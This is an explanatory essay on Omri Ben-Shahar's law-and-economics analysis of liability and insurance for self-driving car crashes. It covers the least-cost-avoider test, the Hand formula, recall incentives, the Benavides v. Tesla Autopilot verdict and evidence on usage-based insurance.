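# Omri Ben-Shahar on liability and insurance for autonomous vehicle crashes

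## Ben-Shahar's approach and the law of car crashes

Omri Ben-Shahar is a law professor at the University of Chicago who works in law and economics, which means judging legal rules by the behaviour they lead to. One question in that field is who should pay when a self-driving car crashes. It could be the person in the car, the car's owner, the company that built it, one of their insurers, or the victim, who bears the loss if nobody else does. The choice can affect safety as well as compensation, because whoever expects to pay for crashes has a reason to prevent them.

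Ben-Shahar came to Chicago in 2008 from the University of Michigan, and had earlier taught economics and law at Tel-Aviv University. He directs Chicago's Coase-Sandor Institute for Law and Economics. The University of Oxford's *Omri Ben-Shahar* page lists contract law, consumer law, insurance law and law and technology among his fields. UChicago News' *Omri Ben-Shahar* mentions his interest in how legal rules lead manufacturers to design safe products, which bears directly on cars. Ben-Shahar (2005) argued that the law weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn about the dangers of products already in use, and his book manuscript *Why Fear Data* discusses insurance pricing that makes human drivers safer. For years he wrote a Forbes column that included pieces on self-driving cars, but this account relies on his scholarly work, not those columns.

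Ben-Shahar is generally friendly to new technology. In the University of Chicago Law School's *AI and the Law* (2024), he complained that regulation dwells on the downsides of AI and neglects the upside. He also called human decisions "awful", but he was talking about predictions of risk in bail and sentencing, so the remark is not evidence of his views on driving.

### How Americans pay for a crash today

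US car crashes injure about 2.4 million people a year and kill nearly 40,000, according to 2015 figures cited in Abraham and Rabin's *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018). In most states, a victim who wants compensation from another driver has to prove negligence, meaning that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A driver who was careful and hit someone anyway owes nothing.

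Courts measure reasonable care against an imaginary ordinary person. *Personalizing Negligence Law* (2016), by Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat of Tel Aviv University, gives the example of a sixty-five-year-old who is driving at thirty-five miles an hour when a child runs into the street after a ball. The court asks whether an average driver could have braked in time from that speed. If so, the speed was reasonable, even if this driver has slow reactions. Ben-Shahar and Porat propose that courts instead hold each driver to an individual standard, based on what they know about him. In their account, the uniform standard remains the rule.

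The negligent driver is liable, but the driver's insurer pays. Victims can also pursue the driver's own savings, but Abraham and Rabin report that they almost never do. The driver therefore pays mainly through a higher premium later, which gives only a weak reason to be careful. In 2018 twelve states instead had no-fault systems, in which injured people first claim on their own insurance and can sue only if their losses pass a threshold. Kyle Logue, a legal scholar who has written with Ben-Shahar on insurance, pointed out in a 2019 article for the Cato Institute that the minimum coverage most states require falls far short of what one serious injury can cost. Health insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers pay much of the rest.

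The manufacturer is liable for a crash only under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) describe product liability as manufacturers' liability for harm to their customers, and doubt that it is worth its cost for many widely sold products. The important category for cars is the design defect, which the victim usually proves by pointing to a safer, affordable design. For example, a lawyer might argue that a cheap shield would have kept the fuel tank from rupturing.

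Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Workers' compensation is a familiar example, since an employer pays for injuries on the job without proof that it was careless. Product liability sounds similar but is often much closer to negligence. As Logue reads the law, proving a defect in most states requires showing that the manufacturer was negligent. His description best fits design claims, which depend on whether the safer design was worth its price.

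All of this suits a world in which people cause crashes by driving badly. Abraham and Rabin cite a federal survey that attributed about 90 percent of crashes to driver error and 2 percent to vehicle defects. They describe lawsuits against carmakers as a very secondary source of compensation.

### Who can prevent the crash most cheaply

The economic case for any of these rules begins with the economist Ronald Coase's view that an accident takes two parties. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997), an encyclopedia essay that surveys other scholars' work, starts from this view. When a car hits a cyclist, the collision would not have happened if either the driver or the cyclist had stayed at home, so identifying the cause does not settle who should pay. Guido Calabresi, another founder of the field, proposed holding the "least-cost avoider" liable, meaning the party that could have prevented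 the accident for less than the others and for less than the harm itself. Liability gives that party a reason to take the cheapest precaution.

Ben-Shahar uses this test, which treats compensation for one crash as the means of influencing behaviour before the next. Not everyone accepts it. The 1997 essay notes that Richard Epstein and others see causation as serving goals besides efficiency, and a victim may well feel that the person who ran her over owes her something whatever the prevention costs were. For that reason, Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss fairness separately and defend their proposal on grounds of justice as well as efficiency.

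Once the right party is in view, the law still has to decide how much care to ask of it. The usual answer is a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article critical of the formula, states it this way: a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that lowers the risk without removing it, P has to stand for the drop in probability that the precaution brings. A law course handout, *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, makes the same point in words: compare the precaution's cost with the amount by which it reduces expected accident cost.

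Ben-Shahar and Porat use an example in which an accident costs the victim $100 and the injurer can choose among three levels of care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $6 | 22% | $22 | $28 |
| Medium | $16 | 10% | $10 | $26 |
| High | $26 | 2% | $2 | $28 |

Going from low to medium care costs another $10. It cuts the chance of a $100 harm by 12 percentage points, which saves $12 on average, so B is less than P × L and the precaution is worth taking. The next step also costs $10 but cuts the risk by only 8 points, which saves $8. A court applying the formula would therefore require no more than medium care. At that level, one encounter in ten would still end in harm, but the court would find nobody negligent.

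Under negligence, a driver who considers only his own costs would choose medium care. It costs him $16, and he owes nothing if an accident happens. Low care costs $6 but exposes him to liability. If he has to pay for every accident, his total is $28. If he pays only for the accidents that medium care would have prevented, his total is $18 ($6 for care and $12 for liability), which is still more than $16. Ben-Shahar thinks the narrower measure is correct and borrows an illustration from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. If a stadium has a nine-foot fence but should have a ten-foot one, the owner should pay only for balls that fly over between nine and ten feet, since a proper fence would not have stopped the higher ones.

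Strict liability leads the driver to the same choice. He now pays for both the care and all the harm, so he bears the full amount in the last column and picks the lowest figure, $26. The two rules therefore produce the same level of care, provided courts set the negligence standard correctly and people respond to it. Logue doubts both conditions. He argues that judges and juries have trouble with the calculations, and that few drivers know how much texting or an abrupt lane change raises their risk.

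### How carefully, and how much

The two rules differ in how they affect a second kind of decision, the choice of activity level. Activity level is how much a party drives, or how many cars it sells, regardless of how careful it is. Care level is how much precaution a party takes each time it drives, or in each car it makes. A person can drive perfectly well and still add to the number of crashes by driving a lot.

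Suppose, to extend the example, that a trip is worth $20 to the driver. Under negligence, he takes medium care, spends $16 and goes. He ignores the remaining $10 of expected harm because it falls on other people, so he takes a $20 trip that costs $26 in total. Under strict liability, he would bear the full $26 and stay at home. Ben-Shahar and Porat call it a standard result in the economics of negligence that people who meet the standard of care do too much of the risky activity, because other people bear the harm that care does not prevent.

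Manufacturers face a similar choice about how many cars to sell. Even a carefully driven car without defects carries some risk of crashing, and under a negligence-based rule the car's price doesn't include the cost of that risk. Logue concludes that manufacturers may sell too many cars.

Putting more of the cost on manufacturers can also go wrong, as a car example in Ben-Shahar's 1997 essay shows. If a carmaker had to pay for accidents that were caused by bad roads and that no extra safety device in the car could prevent, it would have no reason to build safer cars, since extra care would not reduce what it owed. It might make fewer cars instead. Ben-Shahar draws the general lesson from the economist Steven Shavell's work: under strict liability, a party that must pay for too many accidents takes the same care but does less of the activity. The remedy is to limit liability to the harms that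 belong to the activity, which some scholars think is too demanding for courts.

### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

How these ideas apply to a self-driving car depends on what the car can do. Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation under all conditions. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, the person in the driver's seat is driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, but is not driving at Level 3 or above while the automated driving feature is engaged.

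The lower half is driver assistance, which steers or brakes but requires a human to supervise. A Level 2 car can stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front at the same time, but the human must watch the road throughout. According to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, millions of vehicles already have such systems. The upper half is automated driving systems, hardware and software that do all the driving without human supervision, at least in some conditions. When Abraham and Rabin wrote in 2018, not even Level 3 cars were on sale. PAVE's handout gives the local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4.

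Ben-Shahar's essay and his article with Porat use ordinary products and human drivers as their examples, so applying the test to automation is an inference from his general theory. For driver assistance, the inference is fairly conservative. The driver can still prevent many crashes with little effort by paying attention, and a rule that excused the driver from liability would give up that precaution. The manufacturer can also take inexpensive precautions, such as installing a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. Both can be at fault in the same crash, and existing law can hold the driver liable for negligence and the manufacturer liable for a design defect.

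An automated driving system leaves people little chance to prevent crashes by driving carefully. A passenger in a driverless taxi has none, and asking her to watch the road would burden her while barely reducing the risk. Software that a company wrote and can change now controls speed, following distance and braking, so under the least-cost-avoider test the company should usually be liable. Abraham and Rabin, starting from insurance, similarly argue that as individuals do less driving, there is less reason to base liability or premiums on them.

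Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers will share the road with automated cars for a long time, and in a given crash one of them, rather than the company, may have been the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The company also does not fully control how much the cars are driven, because the passenger or owner still decides how many trips to take, even though the software decides how carefully the car makes them.

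Level 3 is awkward because the car drives itself, but the human must take over on request. The regulator counts this as an automated driving system, while Abraham and Rabin limit their category of highly automated vehicles to Levels 4 and 5. If a car crashes just after a takeover request, the parties could dispute whether the human responded too slowly or the request came too late.

NHTSA requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, so a system that switches off just before impact still counts. This reporting rule does not decide who pays. NHTSA also notes that automated driving systems tend to record a lot of data, while many cars with Level 2 driver assistance record little about whether the system was on, and their manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. The evidence is therefore often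 thinnest in driver assistance crashes, where a court may have to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer.

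## Manufacturer liability or driver negligence

An example with invented figures illustrates how the choice of rule affects driver assistance crashes. Suppose a car causes $900 of expected crash losses over its life, all to strangers such as pedestrians. The manufacturer could prevent $300 of these losses with a software fix that costs $200 per car. The driver could prevent another $100 by watching the road, an effort he would pay $50 to avoid. Neither can prevent the remaining $500. Suppose also that courts make no mistakes and that buyers pay the manufacturer's extra costs in full.

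Both precautions are worth taking. Together they cost $250 and leave $500 of losses, for a total of $750, which is the lowest available.

| Rule | Software fix | Driver's precaution | Rise in price | Loss left with victims | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver negligence only | No | Yes | $0 | $800 | $850 |
| Defect-based liability plus driver negligence | Yes | Yes | $200 | $500 | $750 |
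| Strict manufacturer liability, driver excused | Yes | No | $800 | $0 | $800 |
| Strict manufacturer liability, careless driver still pays | Yes | Yes | $700 | $0 | $750 |

If only negligent drivers are liable, the driver watches the road, because $50 of effort saves him $100 in liability. The manufacturer owes nothing, so it leaves out the safety fix. Buyers won't pay $200 for the fix either, because it protects other people.

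Defect-based liability leads the manufacturer to install a $200 design that prevents $300 of harm, because a victim could otherwise cite its absence as a defect. This is roughly how current law should work, and it produces the right precautions. But the price of the car rises by only $200, while victims still bear $500 of harm. Someone who would gain $600 from owning the car, before counting precautions and crashes, buys it even though precautions and crashes cost $750 in total, so too many cars end up on the road.

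Strict manufacturer liability adds the $500 to the price, so that buyer does not buy the car. But if the law also excuses the driver, he has no reason to take $50 worth of care to save the manufacturer $100. The last rule avoids this problem by making him pay for crashes he causes through carelessness.

With these figures, excusing the manufacturer wastes $100 and excusing the driver wastes $50. If watching the road prevented $400 in harm instead of $100, excusing the driver would be the worse mistake, and driver assistance may well be such a case. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no precaution to take, so strict liability doesn't have this drawback there.

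### Faults that appear after the sale

The example assumes that the manufacturer knows about the fix when it sells the car. Manufacturers may discover software faults only after thousands of cars have encountered situations that nobody tested. Ben-Shahar's work on product liability covers such late discoveries, but his examples are drugs and asbestos, so applying it to cars is an inference.

Courts could judge a design by what the manufacturer could have known at the time or by what people have learned since. Ben-Shahar studied the second approach in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* and later summarized his finding that hindsight distorts the manufacturer's choices before launch. Although the hindsight rule is called negligence, it works as strict liability for unforeseeable faults, because a company can do little to avoid paying for them.

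Liability may also affect what a manufacturer does once it suspects a fault. In a preliminary draft, *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, Ben-Shahar (2005) argued that heavier liability can make recalls rarer, because the public treats a recall as an admission of guilt. People who would never have sued then bring claims, including some whose injuries had another cause. His evidence is anecdotal. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the recall, and within a year the company faced close to 15,000 lawsuits.

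In his model, V is the value of each further unit sold, q is the chance that the product is harmful, and H is the harm if it is. The product causes only a share π of the injuries of this kind that its users suffer, and the manufacturer expects to pay for that share if it keeps quiet. After a recall, every earlier buyer with such an injury sues and wins. For each unit still to be sold, the company has already sold α units. Continuing to sell is worth V − π(1 + α)qH to the manufacturer, while a recall costs it αqH. It therefore recalls only when

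V < [π(1 + α) − α] × qH

although society would want a recall whenever V < π × qH.

With invented values of $1,000 for qH, 60 percent for π and 1 for α, a recall is worthwhile for any product whose further sales are worth less than $600 each, but the manufacturer will recall only if they are worth less than $200. If they are worth $400, continuing to sell costs it $800 on balance and a recall costs $1,000, so it keeps selling. If it had already sold two units for each one still to be sold, it would never recall. Doubling the harm that the manufacturer must pay for doubles the gap between the two thresholds. The same distortion weakens its reason to investigate, because it gains little from paying to uncover bad news that it won't act on.

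Ben-Shahar therefore wants to reduce what a manufacturer owes after a recall. One existing tool is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops plaintiffs from using a later safety measure as proof that the product was defective. He also considers punitive damages, a punishment added to the victim's compensation, for companies that delay deliberately, but he doubts that courts could establish what the company knew and when.

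Cars differ from drugs in two relevant ways. First, a software update can repair cars already on the road and so prevent crashes among past buyers, which gives a carmaker more reason to act than a drug company has. The model leaves out this benefit. Second, records from automated driving systems may let victims trace a crash to the software without any announcement, which pushes π towards 100 percent, where the distortion disappears. Driver assistance systems often keep thinner records, so a carmaker gains more by keeping quiet. If the model is right, compulsory recording and crash reports would improve software safety more than larger damages would.

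### Drivers of differing skill

The worked example also has only one kind of driver. In arguing for individual standards of care, Ben-Shahar and Porat distinguish two ways drivers differ that call for different treatment. Skill is how easily a person can take a precaution, and riskiness is how much danger he creates at a given level of care.

In the example, the average driver described earlier should take medium care, for a total cost of $26. A skilled driver, whose precautions cost half the usual amount, should take high care, for a total of $15. An unskilled driver, whose precautions cost 50% more than usual, should take low care, for $31. The order reverses when drivers differ in riskiness instead of skill. A safe driver, who causes half the usual harm, should take low care, for $17, and a risky driver, who causes 50% more harm than usual, should take high care, for $29. If the two types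 are equally common, setting a separate standard for each lowers the average cost to $23 in both cases.

One of their illustrations, written about drivers in general, fits driver assistance closely. If a safety device takes technical skill to use well, it might make sense to require it only of people with that skill. By this logic, a driver who supervises automation well might have to use it, while one who keeps confusing its modes should perhaps leave it off. The second driver would then need to take more of some other precaution, such as driving slowly, because being bad at one precaution makes him riskier.

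The legal scholar Charles Korsmo found the skill half of this argument absurd in practice, because it suggests that bad drivers may go faster and attend to more distractions than good ones. Letting the unskilled driver take low instead of medium care also raises the harm he leaves other people to bear from $10 to $22, and he will still drive too much. Ben-Shahar and Porat offer a hybrid in which courts may raise the standard for an individual but never lower it. That seems to be the only version suited to public roads, since pedestrians cannot tell which drivers are held to a lower standard.

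When software does all the driving, the skill of the person inside no longer matters. Courts could still set different standards for different manufacturers, and under the skill argument, a company that can prevent crashes cheaply would face a stricter one. But Warren Schwartz, a legal scholar whom Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss, argued that individual standards lead people to invest too little in becoming safer. A company might likewise hesitate to become safer if doing so raised its legal duties.

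### Three proposals for the manufacturer's share

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, works within existing product liability law. He expects total crash costs to fall and the industry to bear a larger share of them, "a bigger slice of a smaller pie." On conservative assumptions, he finds the cost large but not extraordinary. His approach keeps the incentives of defect-based liability, but victims would still bear losses like the $500 in the worked example.

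Abraham and Rabin would replace lawsuits over highly automated vehicles with manufacturer-financed compensation. Their reason, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Manufacturers’ liability for crashes in automated vehicles*, is that cars rather than drivers will cause most accidents. They also fault earlier proposals for neglecting the long period in which automated and conventional cars share the road.

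Logue goes furthest, proposing in an article for the Cato Institute that manufacturers pay for crashes involving any new car, whether a person or a computer was driving. Victims would have to show only that the harm arose from the use of the company's vehicle. This would replace product liability for cars, negligence claims against drivers and the no-fault systems. Logue argues that manufacturers would then adopt whatever safety measures saved more than they cost, without trying to guess what would impress a jury.

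Logue's plan would probably limit compensation to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income. He cites estimates that pain and suffering come to more than twice as much as these losses, so less than $100 of the $300 in harm that the software fix prevents would be economic loss. A manufacturer liable only for that part would not spend $200 on the fix, and the plan leaves no defect law to make it do so. The limit could therefore remove much of the safety benefit that Logue wants, though he presents it as a reasonable political compromise.

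Manufacturers often object that heavier liability will delay cars that are safer than human drivers. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) predict that juries will be particularly harsh on automated vehicles, awarding punitive damages more often and in larger amounts, and conclude that some public intervention is necessary. Ben-Shahar sees a similar danger in his recall model, where a company that expects many lawsuits if a fault emerges may hold a valuable product back too long.

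The objection is weaker if strict liability also raises the price of conventional cars. Suppose a conventional car causes $1,500 of expected losses, and strict liability adds $700 to the price of the automated car from the worked example. If the rule covers only automated cars, only the safer car becomes more expensive. If it covers both, the increase is $800 smaller for the automated car. Logue makes this argument for including every new car, and it is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't apply to a scheme confined to automated vehicles. His own plan would have a similar problem for a while if older cars were exempt, because some people would keep them longer to avoid the higher prices. He acknowledges this, and also asks how poorer families would afford a car.

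Some delay in releasing autonomous vehicles may be beneficial. A company whose vehicles crash more often than human drivers do should wait, and liability for those crashes gives it a reason to.

The other main objection is that drivers will stop supervising if someone else pays, which is the wasted $50 in the worked example. Logue expects manufacturers to respond by shifting much of the cost to auto insurers, which can charge careless drivers more. He also argues that most drivers know too little about liability law to respond to it now. If he is right, the threat of liability isn't keeping drivers attentive today, so removing it would lose little, and insurance prices and the car's design would have to keep them attentive instead. It would be safer to have the manufacturer compensate the victim first and then recover money from a driver who ignored the road.

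The economist Steven Shavell makes a more fundamental criticism. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, he modelled a future in which all cars are autonomous and found that strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks the same as they would be with no liability. He would have those responsible pay damages to the state, so victims would presumably need their own insurance. His result concerns a world without human drivers, so it does not settle how to handle liability while autonomous cars share the road with them.

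### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

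McGee was plainly at fault. He admitted that stopping at signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. But Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, and still let drivers turn Autopilot on elsewhere. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.

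Earlier litigation had favoured Tesla. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. In *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, Stempel (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom ruled McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and misrepresentation, but the claims about design and warnings went to the jury.

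The jurors put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that they valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, which Stempel (2026), in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

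Who counts as the least-cost avoider depends on the moment considered. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla could have acted earlier, when it designed the system and when the strikeouts accumulated. Under Ben-Shahar and Porat's approach, a record like McGee's would justify demanding more care from him. Tesla could also have used that record to restrict Autopilot for one unusually risky driver without taking it away from everyone else.

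The case also bears on whether automation makes drivers careless. The plaintiffs' experts blamed McGee's complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. One of them, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot. McGee took his eyes off the road even though he was legally responsible for his driving throughout.

When drivers are this unresponsive, dividing the damages can weaken the manufacturer's incentive to make the car safer. If a careless driver shares the blame in every crash that the $200 fix would prevent, and the manufacturer pays only a third of the $300 in losses, the fix saves the manufacturer only $100, so it leaves the fix out. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but a jury may not choose the right amount.

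Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups and an insurers' association argue that the verdict will deter companies from offering new safety technology. The plaintiffs had proposed three safer designs: software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The business groups reply that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash.

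Industry custom is a weak defence under the Hand formula, since a precaution can be worth its cost before anyone has adopted it. One precaution that looks particularly hard to dismiss is blocking Autopilot on roads where Tesla's own manual advised against using it. The groups have a stronger argument about braking, because a car that stops for imaginary hazards can cause a rear-end collision, and that risk counts as part of the precaution's cost. They also point out that Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made the product. That rule avoids the hindsight problem Ben-Shahar identified.

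The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla. If the court won't overturn the verdict, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, notes that the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 over crash data that Tesla had denied having but an outside researcher recovered. When such data is missing, victims have a harder time tracing a crash to the software, which in Ben-Shahar's model makes silence more profitable for the manufacturer.

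The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee that March, but its sponsor can file it again.

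## Insurance as a way to make drivers safer

Liability gives drivers less reason to be careful when their insurers pay. In the earlier example, moving from low to medium care cost a driver $10 and prevented $12 of expected harm to others. If an insurer pays for the harm and charges the same premium however he drives, he saves $10 by staying at low care. Economists call this tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss "moral hazard." On this view, insurance undoes much of what liability achieves.

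In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurance can reduce moral hazard instead of causing it. Once an insurer has collected the premium, every crash it prevents saves it money. Competition also encourages prevention, because an insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers. Insurers also tend to know more about risk than drivers or the state do. A driver knows that he texts at the wheel, but it takes a company with many thousands of claims to work out how much texting adds to the cost of crashes. Courts see only the evidence the two sides present, and regulators often inspect a small sample of conduct and lose no money when they misjudge a risk.

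The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of the article, describes the tools insurers use. They set each customer's premium using application forms, data pooled with other insurers and the customer's past claims. They coach customers on safety, and product liability insurers review designs and warnings. They also reward precautions that protect other people. For example, car owners who install Lojack, a hidden transmitter for finding stolen cars, often get a 20 percent discount because the device deters car theft in general. Insurers also fund research, including the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and have lobbied for mandatory airbags.

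After a loss, adjusters apply simple rules, such as presuming that a driver who hit another car from behind was at fault. These rules are easier to follow than an instruction to take reasonable care. Insurers also supervise repairs and run the legal defence, and they can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application.

Unlike a legal standard, a premium discount lets drivers choose whether to take a precaution. Suppose an insurer takes $12 off the premium for the precaution above. A skilled driver who can take it for $5 will accept, and an unskilled driver who would need to spend $15 will decline. Ben-Shahar and Porat wanted individual standards of care to produce the same choices, but with premiums no court has to measure anyone's skill, and the driver who declines pays for the extra danger in his premium.

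These tools work only on losses the insurer pays for. In no-fault states, where injured people claim first on their own policies, an insurer gains less by stopping its customers from hurting strangers. Premiums there also favour heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside but do more damage to everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Logue therefore see advantages in fault-based liability for drivers. They think similar reasoning strengthens the case for strict product liability for consumer products in general, because manufacturers' insurers examine designs, while health insurers do not know which products their customers own. Low coverage limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent harm. An insurer that owes at most the state minimum may save no more money by preventing a death than by preventing a moderately serious injury, so its discounts can undervalue precautions that mainly save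 lives.

Many drivers could not pay for a serious injury, and the threat of losing money they do not have deters them little. This weakens the objection that the tools repair only part of the damage insurance does to incentives, and leave drivers less careful than they would be if they paid for everything themselves. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) includes this inability to pay in a framework for judging when insurance reduces harm, and notes that researchers have documented both successes and failures. When the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey reviewed *Outsourcing Regulation* for Jotwell in 2012, its claims had not yet been tested empirically, but tracking devices in cars have since provided some evidence.

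### How usage-based insurance works

Auto insurers traditionally set premiums using factors that correlate with crashes, such as age, sex, marital status and credit score. Drivers don't learn to drive better from premiums set this way. For example, a man's premium falls when he marries, even though marriage doesn't change how he drives.

Some insurers also charge by the mile, which gives drivers a reason to drive less. Economists predicted that per-mile premiums would reduce driving by 8 to 10 percent. Ben-Shahar doubts that the effect is that large, because people pay premiums in lump sums and think of them as a fixed cost.

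Usage-based insurance bases premiums on recorded driving behaviour, so it also affects how carefully people drive. Ben-Shahar argued for it in a draft, *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, which he published as *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?* (2023), and again in *Why Fear Data*, his book under contract with Harvard University Press. All of this work on tracking concerns human drivers.

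Insurers start by recording how people drive. In 2008 Progressive, a large American insurer, launched Snapshot, a device that logs the car's movements second by second. It records mileage, sharp cornering, rapid acceleration, hard braking, night driving and location. Other insurers use phone apps, which can also detect texting, or sensors already in the car.

The insurer then turns the recording into a score by comparing it with the driving of people who went on to crash. Progressive counts a hard brake when a car slows by at least 8 miles per hour within one second. It found that drivers who do this more than eight times in 500 miles are 73 percent more likely to have an accident. According to Ben-Shahar, insurers give less weight to things drivers cannot control, such as road type and time of day.

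Finally, the insurer adjusts the premium based on the score. Tesla's insurance arm recalculates the premium every month. In its early programme, Progressive instead monitored drivers for as little as 30 days and then gave them a lasting discount.

Ben-Shahar gives three reasons why this makes people drive more safely:

- **Money.** A driver pays a traffic fine only if someone catches him, whereas the premium comes up with every bill.
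- **Feedback.** Over 90 percent of drivers rate themselves above average, and a device that beeps at a dangerous manoeuvre may correct some of them.
- **Being watched.** Drivers who know that someone is scoring them may act less on impulse. He calls this one his own speculation.

A two-month Swedish experiment that Ben-Shahar cites suggests that financial penalties reduce speeding more than tracking alone. The researchers paid drivers a lump sum to accept tracking, and deducted money from some of them each time they broke the speed limit. Drivers who faced deductions cut their violations by 64 percent, compared with 15 percent for those who were only tracked.

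### What the studies measured

The largest estimate comes from Reimers and Shiller (2018), in *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection*. Insurers introduced tracking in different states at different times, so the two economists could check whether fatal crashes fell more where more insurers offered it. They used data from 1994 to 2014 and allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Each additional insurer went with a 1.6 percent fall in the number of vehicles in fatal crashes. By 2014 the average state had 2.88 such insurers, and surveys suggested that about 9 percent of drivers had enrolled. Reimers and Shiller therefore reasoned:

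1.6% × 2.88 = 4.61% fewer vehicles in fatal crashes

4.61% ÷ 9% = 51% lower risk for each enrolled driver

They also looked at where cars crashed. Better roads in Alabama cannot explain why cars from Alabama crash less in Texas, but tracking can, because it continues wherever the car goes. The decline still appeared in this test in the first few years after insurers introduced tracking.

Ben-Shahar repeats the 51 percent figure, which Reimers and Shiller present as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The 1.6 percent estimate behind it has a standard error of 0.84 percentage points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 3.3 percent. By the same arithmetic, the reduction for an enrolled driver could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

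The timing is also hard to reconcile with so large an effect. An earlier version of the study, Reimers and Shiller's *Proprietary Data, Competition, and Consumer Effort* (2018), reports that Progressive typically tracked people for about 30 days, Liberty Mutual for 90 and The Hartford for 180, while Allstate tracked them constantly. The benefit seemed to fade after about three years, so Reimers and Shiller concluded that drivers make an effort while the insurer is watching but do not form lasting habits. If they are right, a month of tracking could hardly halve a driver's risk for a whole year.

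Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used records from one large insurer that offered possible discounts in return for short-term tracking. Drivers who accepted became 30 percent safer while the insurer tracked them. Safer drivers were also more likely to accept, but Ben-Shahar reports that improved driving accounts for 64 percent of the difference in risk between those who accepted and other customers. He describes the data as covering a million enrolled drivers, but according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, the million or so were the insurer's customers, and only some of them enrolled. The study is still the best evidence of the three because it separates changed driving from the choice to enrol, although it measures risk in general rather than deaths.

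*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) uses detailed driving records from an insurer that tracked participants for six months. Ben-Shahar cites the published version, in which hard braking fell by 21 percent and participants earned an average discount of 12 percent. Some of the paper's details support his explanations. Drivers braked hard less often the day after a safety alert, which suggests that feedback helped, and they improved more in states with expensive insurance, which suggests that money did too. But only cars with a tracking device produce such records, so the 21 percent drop is measured against participants' own earlier driving, not against untracked drivers.

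To estimate how less hard braking would affect deaths, Ben-Shahar uses an OECD estimate that a 5 percent reduction in speeding may prevent as many as 20 percent of deaths. He argues that if half of the fall in hard braking came from lower speeds, deaths would fall by around 30 percent. This inference is weak because a driver who brakes hard 10 percent less often may not have reduced his speed by nearly that much.

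### From volunteers to every driver

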